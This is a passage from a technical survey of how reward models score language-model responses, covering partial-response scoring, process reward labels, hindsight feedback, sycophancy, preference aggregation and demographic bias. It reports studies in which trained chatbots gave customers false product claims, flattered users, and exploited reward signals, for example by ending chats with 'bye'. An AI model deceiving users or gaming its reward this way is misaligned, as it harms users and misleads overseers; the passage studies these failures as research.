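The end marker, the special token that closes a response, could explain part of the disagreement. In these networks, the output at a token cannot depend on later text, so scoring a prefix alone gives the same number as reading the score at that point in the full response, unless a token such as the end marker is added after the prefix. Nikulkov read the raw output at the middle token, with no end marker. Standard training does not optimize the output at that position.

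Many scoring programs add an end marker automatically. The network then scores the response at the kind of position it was trained on, but the input looks like a complete answer that stops early. Such a score measures how good the response would be if it ended there, which is the quality interpretation applied to a fragment. Sun and colleagues describe their input as the prompt joined to the partial response, and Wang and colleagues describe scoring the first 100 tokens. Neither description rules out an end marker.

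A sentence-by-sentence example from Qiu and colleagues partly fits this account. In an answer about statistical variance, the sentence "you can use the following formula:" lowered the score by 6.1. A score that forecast the finished answer would hardly change, because a formula would be expected to follow, whereas an answer that ended at the colon would be clearly incomplete. But in an answer about Python, the single word "Example:" raised the score by 3.05, so unfinished text does not always lower the score.

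The marker could plausibly explain the higher correlations, and scoring the same prefixes with and without it would be an easy test. The studies also differ in other ways, including the reward model, the length of the prefix and the pooling of prompts, so the higher correlations can't be attributed to the marker alone. Even the highest correlation doesn't show whether the reward model is forecasting the ending or rating the text already written.

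### Process reward models and rollout labels

Process reward models trained on value labels are trained to forecast whether a partial solution will reach the right answer. Because human verdicts on every step are expensive, developers often get these labels from rollouts, in which a language model finishes the solution from a given step several times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, examined this practice in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, using eight rollouts per step. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that reached the right answer, and the hard label is "correct" if at least one did.

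In the earlier problem, a shop sells 12 loaves at $3 and 5 cakes at $8. Suppose a solution begins "12 loaves at $3 bring in $34." The step is wrong, but the model that finishes the solution often rechecks its arithmetic, and six of the eight rollouts reach the correct total of $76. The step gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of "correct". The soft label is an accurate estimate of the chance of success, but it doesn't measure whether the step itself is correct.

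The opposite error occurs on hard problems, where the model fails even from a valid step.

| Step | Valid? | Chance that a rollout succeeds | Chance of the hard label "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine step | Yes | 0.9 | Over 99.9% |
| Slip that the model usually repairs | No | 0.75 | Over 99.9% |
| First move on a difficult route | Yes | 0.1 | 57% |
| Slip that the model seldom repairs | No | 0.1 | 57% |

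The last column is the chance that at least one of the eight rollouts succeeds. The third and fourth steps get the same labels on average even though only one is valid, and more rollouts would not distinguish them. Using a stronger model for the rollouts would change all four rows, even with the same solutions.

Zhang and colleagues trained process reward models on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, and is low if either is low. They also used each model to pick the best of eight solutions on seven mathematics benchmarks.

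| Source of the step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, public Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Verdicts of a language model, same data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Verdicts of people, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Human verdicts were the best training data for finding errors, even with less than a third as many examples as the team's own rollout data. The second and third rows give a cleaner comparison because only the labels differ, and there verdicts led by 6.4 points. In best-of-8 selection the order partly reversed, and the team's own rollout labels were slightly ahead. The differences are small, and none of the four beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2 percent. Still, a reversal makes sense because best-of-8 rewards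 choosing a solution with the right answer, regardless of its steps, and rollout labels measure the chance of a right answer.

Results by difficulty fit the worked case. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the model trained on the team's own rollouts accepted 91.2 percent of flawless solutions, close to the 95.3 percent for the model trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3 percent, while the model trained on human labels accepted 87.3 percent. This gap would be expected if valid steps on hard problems had often received low labels. By contrast, the Math-Shepherd model accepted 93.8 percent of flawless OlympiadBench solutions but located the error in only 7.4 percent of flawed ones.

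The team addressed this by keeping a solution only when the rollouts and a language model's judgments put the first error in the same place. About 40 percent of the data remained, and a model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's judgments. This filtering removes examples where a step's validity doesn't match the solution's eventual success, so training on the remaining data does less to push the model toward representing one rather than the other.

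ProcessBench therefore measures the ability to judge steps, and a perfect forecaster would lose marks for not flagging errors that the model later corrects. This limits what the benchmark can show about how well Nikulkov's method forecasts. A version trained on mathematics, with labels only for final answers, averaged 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier model of that kind. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on step labels averaged 73.5. Nikulkov's method averaged 23.7 when trained on general preference data.

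### Direct preference optimization as a forecast

Implicit reward models have a theoretical claim to be forecasters without any added loss. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, argue that direct preference optimization teaches a language model a Q-function: the total reward still to come, including the penalty for leaving the reference policy, if a particular token comes next and the optimal policy continues from there. For text so far s and next token a, the optimal policy satisfies

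> β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the text so far. A language model computes a raw number for each possible next token and converts these numbers into probabilities. On this argument, those raw numbers are the Q-values, up to scale and a constant.

A shorter route shows what the argument implies for prefixes. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities, π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z(x), over all responses that begin with a given prefix leads to

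> β log(π(prefix) / π₀(prefix)) = V(prefix) − V(prompt)
>
> V(prefix) = β log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's completions)

The left side is the implicit reward of the prefix, computed as for a full response. It equals the value of the prefix minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so for a given prompt it ranks prefixes by how well they can be expected to end.

This forecast gives more weight to good endings. Suppose half of the reference policy's completions earn 1 and half earn 0. The ordinary average is 0.5, but with β at 0.1, V is 0.93, because the optimized policy would mostly produce completions that earn 1. An implicit and an explicit model could therefore both forecast perfectly and still give the same prefix different values.

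The derivation assumes that both responses in a comparison start from the same prompt and that no reward follows the end of either, which is true of ordinary preference data. It also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the total reward of each response, and that training has found the optimal policy for the reward it has learned. These last two assumptions are idealizations. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward, so calling a model a Q-function tells us little unless we also know whether training found the right reward.

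Their evidence on that point is a few examples. In one, they changed a correct summary of a post about a job offer to say that the salary was $250,000 and the job was a management position. The token-level rewards of a trained model with 2.8 billion parameters were low at those two errors and changed little elsewhere. They call this result qualitative and ask for larger studies.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that training constrains only the total score of a response, not how that total is divided among tokens. Comparisons of finished solutions leave the same ambiguity. The score of a prefix may therefore reflect formatting or other accidents. The objection would not apply if the comparisons covered every possible response, because the probabilities of all full responses determine the probability of every prefix. But real datasets contain only a few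 responses per prompt, and the probabilities of the others depend on how the network generalizes.

Nikulkov's experiments include implicit models trained in this style on the same data as his others. They picked the preferred response from its first half 73.6 to 79.8 percent of the time, far above the standard explicit models, but from the whole response only 78.2 to 84.4 percent of the time. This is weaker support for Rafailov and colleagues than it appears, because an implicit score is a sum over tokens, so the first half's score helps predict the total even if it doesn't forecast the second half. If the two halves contributed equally and independently to the gap in score between two responses, a model that was right 83 percent of the time on whole responses would be right 75 percent of the time at the midpoint. The observed midpoint accuracies are only a few points higher than this calculation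 predicts.

Qiu and colleagues' tree search gives some practical support for the idea that the score can forecast how an unfinished response will end. When responses could run to 192 tokens, the search beat best-of-128 in 63.6 percent of comparisons using an implicit reward that gave more weight to early tokens, but in only 50.5 percent using an explicit reward model. The advantage shrank as responses got longer and had disappeared by 768 tokens, when the search with the implicit reward won 51.3 percent of comparisons.

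Gao and colleagues keep the log ratio but divide it by the length so far and train it at every prefix, using the correctness of the final answer as the label. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method achieved an average F1 of 39.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a model trained with direct preference optimization and 25.4 for one trained on whole-response correctness. They describe the score as a way to tell promising prefixes from unpromising ones rather than as a calibrated probability. The chance of success depends on the policy that finishes the solution, so they keep retraining the reward model on fresh responses as the policy changes.

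## Testing whether the score forecasts consequences for the user

A finished response can still have future value because its reader may act on it. An annotator who rates advice as helpful is usually guessing what will happen to the person who takes it, based mostly on the advice itself. A response can therefore earn a higher rating by making the annotator too optimistic, which violates the regret model's assumption that people predict outcomes correctly. A reward model trained on these ratings will learn the error.

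### Foresight value and hindsight value

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the guess and the result separately. Both definitions use EU(s, z), the utility a user can expect after a conversation if the world is in state s and the conversation has left the user with beliefs z.

> foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that the person considers likely
>
> hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the states s that a separate world model considers likely

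The world model is a language model that simulates what happens after the user acts. Its prompt can leave out the conversation, so the chatbot's claims cannot affect its estimate of the facts or of how the user's decision turns out. The conversation still affects hindsight value through z, because it affects what the user decides to do.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback helps even when the world model is inaccurate, because the model's errors do not depend on what the chatbot said, so a policy gains nothing by exaggerating. This argument covers misleading the rater, but a policy could still exploit the errors by learning to steer users toward choices that the world model overrates.

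The simulation also has to run long enough. If the user discounts each later step by a factor γ and the rater sees the N steps that follow, the missing part of the difference in utility is at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards for one step. With γ at 0.9, the bound is 1.1 times that range after 20 steps and 0.05 times after 50.

### One purchase, judged before and after

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise customers about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the features, so the customer has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 11,000 judgements for each task, 1,000 of them for validation.

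They measured each customer's true utility by a fixed rule:

> 0 if the customer buys nothing
>
> −1 if the purchase lacks the feature the customer required
>
> otherwise, the lowest price of any option with that feature, divided by the price paid

In one example, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C have 8K resolution, but the product list does not specify option B's.

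| Customer's choice | Utility if B lacks 8K | Utility if B has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| A, at $1,860 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B, at $1,010 | −1 | 1 |
| C, at $1,438 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C. Suppose that B lacks 8K and a rater compares the two conversations. If the rater believes the claim about B, buying B seems to be worth 1 and buying C 0.70, so the false advice seems better by 0.30. Once the rater learns that B lacks 8K, buying B is worth −1 and buying C is worth 1, so the honest advice is better by 2. Using these differences as score gaps, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 57 percent of raters will prefer the false advice before learning that B lacks 8K and 88 percent will prefer the honest advice afterwards.

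A rater who doubts the claim would choose differently. If the rater thinks the claim is true with probability p, buying B has an expected utility of 2p − 1 and buying C has an expected utility of 1 − 0.30p. The rater prefers the false advice only if p is above 0.87. Immediate ratings therefore favour false claims that sound certain over those that sound hesitant.

### Satisfaction and utility after training

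The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After outcomes simulated by the 7B model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

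During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. Only a purchase without the required feature has negative utility, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers made such a purchase. Training with simulated outcomes made average utility positive, even when the much weaker 7B model simulated them. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses with Llama-3-8B. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model, so the misleading labels were enough to cause the problem.

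In these runs, the rater learned how the purchase turned out but not what the customer had missed. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and the other at $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome looked perfect to the rater, although the utility was 770/950, or about 0.81.

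Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained by direct preference optimization. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and chose whether to return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
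| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly equal first ratings, so a reward model trained on those ratings could hardly have learned which chatbot served its customers better. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between people's first ratings and their utility. Real people took part in the study, but they made hypothetical purchases and chose from prepared questions with prepared answers.

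The simulated rater's accuracy is less certain. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time. If the true agreement rate were 74 percent, ten agreements out of ten would still happen about once in 20 tries, and a majority vote hides disagreement among individuals. The tasks were also unusually easy to simulate, since a product list shows whether a television has 8K. A simulated outcome for a decision such as whether to leave a job would be another guess, because there is no similar list to check.

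### Approval from real users

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over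 time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they shared a weakness with the new reward signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from short-term approval.

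Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same tension in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on their values. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

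Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's moral judgements or sent messages it had written for them. This is partly a result of the selection method, because expressions of regret were among the signs. When users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average. Hindsight improves a rating only if the person recognizes the bad outcome. The television buyer learns that 8K is missing, but someone who believes a conspiracy theory may never find out that it is false.

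Users' ratings favoured disempowering responses, but a reward model's scores do not necessarily favour them. Sharma and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, and selected among them with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not substantially raise or lower the share of disempowering responses.

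Acting on advice is a stronger endorsement than giving it a thumbs-up, but people may follow advice that doesn't benefit them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. A measure of general well-being could miss a solved practical problem. Still, even a score that perfectly predicted whether people would follow advice might not predict whether it would help them.

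### Training on whole conversations and later behaviour

Ordinary preference data contain little information about how a conversation develops. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that the two conversations in a pair often differ only in the last turn. *InterMT* (2025) describes training reward models on comparisons of whole conversations instead of single turns.

Simulation can also replace the comparisons. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had a language model play the user and continue the conversation after each candidate response:

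> reward for a response = average of R(whole conversation) over simulated continuations

R combines success at the task, a penalty for the amount of text, and a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was. In one case, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. Response A gave code with several steps the user hadn't asked for, while response B asked what the user needed. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated A higher. The simulated reward was much higher for B, because the conversation after B led to code that passed every test.

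In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three randomly assigned assistants: the trained one, the same model without this training, or that model prompted to ask questions. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with the trained assistant, and its users spent 10.4 percent less time than those given the model without this training. Participants gave their final ratings at the end of the session, so the study tests foresight within a conversation but doesn't measure the conversation's later effects. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that policies trained over several turns with a simulated user still exploited the reward model, for example by asking many questions.

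A better test compares the score with what real users did next. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a response would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in 1,000. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. The researchers then trained two policies partly on this score. The average score rose by 18 percent for the first policy and 33 percent for the second, while the live rate rose by 9.7 and 28 percent. The differences between the increases in score and in live rate are within sampling error.

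The score therefore forecast a real event, but one of little benefit to the user. It was poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Users often gave hearts to friendly farewells, so the word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of the more strongly optimized policy's responses, up from 0.7 percent, and the policy sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The policy's score from a separate helpfulness reward model fell by 16 percent.

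Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep returning, can be much harder to model. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, ran into this difficulty with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. Their model estimates the probability of 39 later events, including the user gaining an insight, complaining, or returning within some number of days. The score for a response is a weighted sum of these probabilities:

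> score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₃₉p₃₉

Any one reply has little effect on whether a user returns the next week, so the predicted chances of returning barely differed between candidate replies. In simulated conversations, selecting replies by those chances alone raised predicted retention less than half as much as selecting by a combination of 26 signals. A second model predicted retention from the simulated conversations. Where both its predictions and live experiments showed a significant effect, the direction of change matched in 86 percent of comparisons. In a live trial, a policy trained on the combined score increased retention.

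A score can forecast retention correctly and still reward sycophancy. Selecting only for signs that the user would agree produced about 95 percent of the gain in predicted retention that the combination did. Users also showed less distress, but their messages were shorter, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. The company cites an association between using Ash and improvement in depression, but this does not establish that persuading people to return reduces their depression.

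These models predict later behaviour well when it comes soon, but less well when it is rare or distant. It is less certain that they predict it better than ordinary reward models, because Han and colleagues do not report how well a standard preference model would have predicted the same hearts. Preference votes do miss some later behaviour. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits for an answer made users less likely to keep asking questions, an effect that did not show in their votes.

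### Distinguishing a forecast from a copied mistake

The television example can test whether a reward model forecasts outcomes or copies raters' mistaken expectations. The tester keeps both conversations word for word and changes only the product list, so that B lacks 8K in one version and has it in the other. For each version, the tester subtracts the score for the conversation recommending C from the score for the one recommending B, then compares the two differences.

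| What the score represents | Gap if B lacks 8K | Gap if B has 8K |
|---|---|---|
| The actual outcome | −2 | 0.30 |
| The forecast of a rater who believes the chatbot | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| An equal mixture | −0.85 | 0.30 |

The test works only if the reward model's input includes the product list. If the input contains only the conversations, it is the same in both versions and the gap cannot change. Similarly, a reward model that was not given the story could score only how convincing an argument sounded. A reward model without the list can still learn from outcomes how often claims of this kind are true. If confident claims about unlisted features are true half the time, a model trained on outcomes should score the recommendation of B well below the recommendation of C. A model trained on the ratings of trusting customers should score the recommendation of B higher.

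For advice about health or careers, a tester cannot edit the facts and needs records of both the first rating and the later outcome. The advice should be assigned at random, since people who seek different advice may differ in other ways. The tester should then look at cases where most raters preferred the advice that led to worse results. If the reward model scores the advice that worked better higher in these cases more often than chance, it has information about consequences that the raters lacked or ignored. The test uses cases where most raters were wrong because a model trained on many ratings can average out one rater's careless error even if it has no information about outcomes.

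## Testing whose judgement the score reflects

Training on many ratings cancels out careless errors, but annotators also disagree because they want different things, and the reward model has to resolve those disagreements into a single score. Saying that the score reflects its annotators can mean that it averages their choices, that it is closer to some groups' opinions than to others', or that the network represents who is judging.

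It takes separate evidence to show that a reward model's score favours a group's tastes, that annotators belonged to that group, and that the model represents who belongs to it. If 90 percent of annotators are under 40, a model that averages their choices will favour younger people's tastes without representing anyone's age. A score can also favour a group to which no annotator belonged, because the reward model gets some of its preferences from the base model's pretraining. And a network might represent that a prompt's writer is British, based on the spelling, without this affecting the score.

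### How training settles disagreements

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the labelling instructions. The paper proves that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others.

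The reason lies in the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, a small change in any one response's score leaves the loss unchanged, which happens only when that response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

> Σ σ(r(A) − r(other)) = Σ P(A preferred to other)

Both sums run over all responses, and each response counts as beating itself half the time. The right side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left side rises with r(A), so a response with more wins must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

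Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4. C beats only A, 40 percent of the time, for a total of 0.4. B therefore gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A to B. Solving the equations gives scores of 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C.

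| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are off by about 18 percentage points on every pair, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the same pattern in an example where five people choose a favourite colour. Three of them rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6.

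The outcome depends on which responses the developer includes. Without C, A would score 0.41 above B. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, reverses that order even though no annotator has changed their mind. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their rankings. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a network that can give each response any score. Real datasets have only a few responses per prompt, so the network must generalize from other prompts, and the ranking will only approximate a Borda count. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), later work shows that standard training does follow the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison, and that reweighting the loss can also enforce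 majority rule.

Neither rule accounts for how much a choice matters to the person making it. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from richer families that have no use for information about a grant for poor students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 unit less useful to 80 percent of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20 percent. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but four in five users prefer the answer without it, so that answer scores 1.39 higher. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 2,000 units. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, but standard training does rank responses by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to all of them.

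### Estimating disagreement as well as a score

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, trains the network to return a range of possible scores for each response. In one version the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted choice is

> P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. The spread stands for disagreement among the labels, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

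The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model isn't given the criterion used for each comparison. They then collected jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and paired a safe response to each prompt with a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher.

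| Training labels | Score used | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | Standard | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Both | Mean-and-spread version, ordinary scoring | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Both | Mean-and-spread version, 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Both | Categorical version, ordinary scoring | 32.1 | 66.2 |
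| Both | Categorical version, 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Learning the spread did not help by itself, since both versions did worse than the standard model under ordinary scoring. The improvement came from ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. Suppose a harmful but useful answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the mean puts the harmful answer first, but ranking by the 1st percentile puts the refusal first, with −0.66 against −3.65.

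The estimated spread also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the mean-and-spread version, the text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when all labels concerned helpfulness, 77 percent when all concerned harmlessness, and 53 percent when the researchers combined the two kinds of label. So a network can learn from a response's text that labels for such responses conflict, without representing any annotator.

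### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

To find out whether scores favour some groups, Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with survey respondents. She presented each survey question as a prompt and each answer option as a response, then turned the scores into shares:

> share of option c = exp(r(q, c)) / Σ exp(r(q, option))

The sum runs over all the options, including c. Any amount that depends only on the question cancels, so the arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the shares. She then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of all respondents and of each demographic group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

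Two of her datasets contain opinions. OpinionQA has 493 questions from American surveys by the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 groups, and PRISM records people's ratings of their own conversations with chatbots. The other two, BBQ and StereoSet, test for stereotypes.

The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 for one model to 0.930 for another. The order of the groups varied less between models. On OpinionQA, the rank correlation between models averaged 0.67, and it was higher for rankings of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) than for rankings of ethnic groups (0.3) or of citizens and non-citizens (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

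The differences between models are hard to interpret because the shares depend on the scale of the scores. Three options with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 get shares of 51, 31 and 19 percent. Multiplying the scores by five raises the top share to 92 percent without reordering the options, and a developer could undo that change by adjusting β. Survey answers are rarely that lopsided, so a model with small score gaps may match every group better simply because its shares are more even.

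Some of the agreement about groups could have the same cause. A scorer that rated all options equally would still rank the groups, putting those with the most internal disagreement at the top. Comparing each reward model with that flat scorer would show how much of its group ranking comes from opinions. It would not show whether those opinions came from annotators or from pretraining. Most of the data date from 2024, and the models are older than those developers use now.

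Elle also tried to steer the scores toward a target group by adding text to the prompt. The text described a person from the group, asked the model to answer as such a person, or gave a survey question and answer that identified the group. The effects were small, and most models matched a group better without the added text.

### Dialect and stereotypes

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 benchmark items, both prompts and responses, into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. All 17 reward models were less accurate at picking the preferred response in the translated items, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. This shows that the scores serve speakers of the dialect less well. It does not show that the models score text lower for being in the dialect,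 because each comparison is between two responses in the same dialect. The models may be worse at interpreting it.

Direct comparisons of the two dialects gave conflicting results. All 17 models scored the original responses above the rule-based machine translations, often by a wide margin. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine significantly favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference. The machine translations may have lost points for sounding unnatural, since evaluators had rated the naturalness of one set of the rules at about 3 out of 5. The test on human texts also has a weakness, because the texts came without prompts and the researchers left the prompt empty.

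Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten reward models on reasoning problems written in both mainstream English and African American English, with the same correct answer to each version. On average, the answer scored higher with the mainstream English prompt on algorithm problems (by 0.43) and with the African American English prompt on logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). The gap on mathematics was not significant. She concludes that the models' dialect preferences are unstable. But only the prompts differ in dialect here, and the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score can differ between prompts. Arbitrary zero points would produce small gaps like these, which change direction from task to task.

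*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that three reward models gave identical responses different scores when the prompt described different users, and that the models differed in which user descriptions led to higher scores. These results don't show whether the description changes how a model scores one response relative to another. Comparing the score gap between two responses across users would test this.

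Tests for stereotypes usually compare two responses to one prompt, which avoids the problem. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) examined 27 models, including policies scored by their implicit rewards. On StereoSet, each model scored a sentence that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was nearly neutral overall, choosing the contradicting sentence 49 percent of the time, but the rate was about 60 percent for religion, 57 percent for race, 42 percent for occupations and 36 percent for gender. Of the 16 explicit reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse.

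Another test of gender bias, WinoGender, gave different results. It changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. Six of the 16 models leaned toward male pronouns, four toward female ones and six toward neither. One model, ArmoRM, was nearly neutral about pronouns but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models studied most closely. A claim that a reward model favours men or women therefore needs to specify the test. The wording of the prompt also matters, since an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reversed one model's overall result on StereoSet.

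These tests measure what raises a score but cannot show that the annotators' preferences are the cause. Showing this requires changing the labels and keeping everything else the same, which is easier when the annotators are language models.

### AI judges as annotators

Many preference labels now come from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the family of reward models used for several results in earlier sections, lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and others among its annotators. These AI judges worked from nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators. A developer can give an AI judge exact instructions, but the judge's labels may still depart from them.

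Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) measured such a departure in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a list of separately scored behaviours. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each ranked candidate responses, using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then fitted a reward, a weighted sum of 89 behaviour scores, to each model's rankings.

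The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet sycophancy had a positive weight in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings. Its weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. All three judges had the same written principles, so the principles alone did not determine which traits their rankings favored. Some of the difference could come from the responses being ranked, because each model wrote and scored its own. Since the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty. Policies trained on the corrected reward were much less influenced by whether a user claimed to like or dislike a text.

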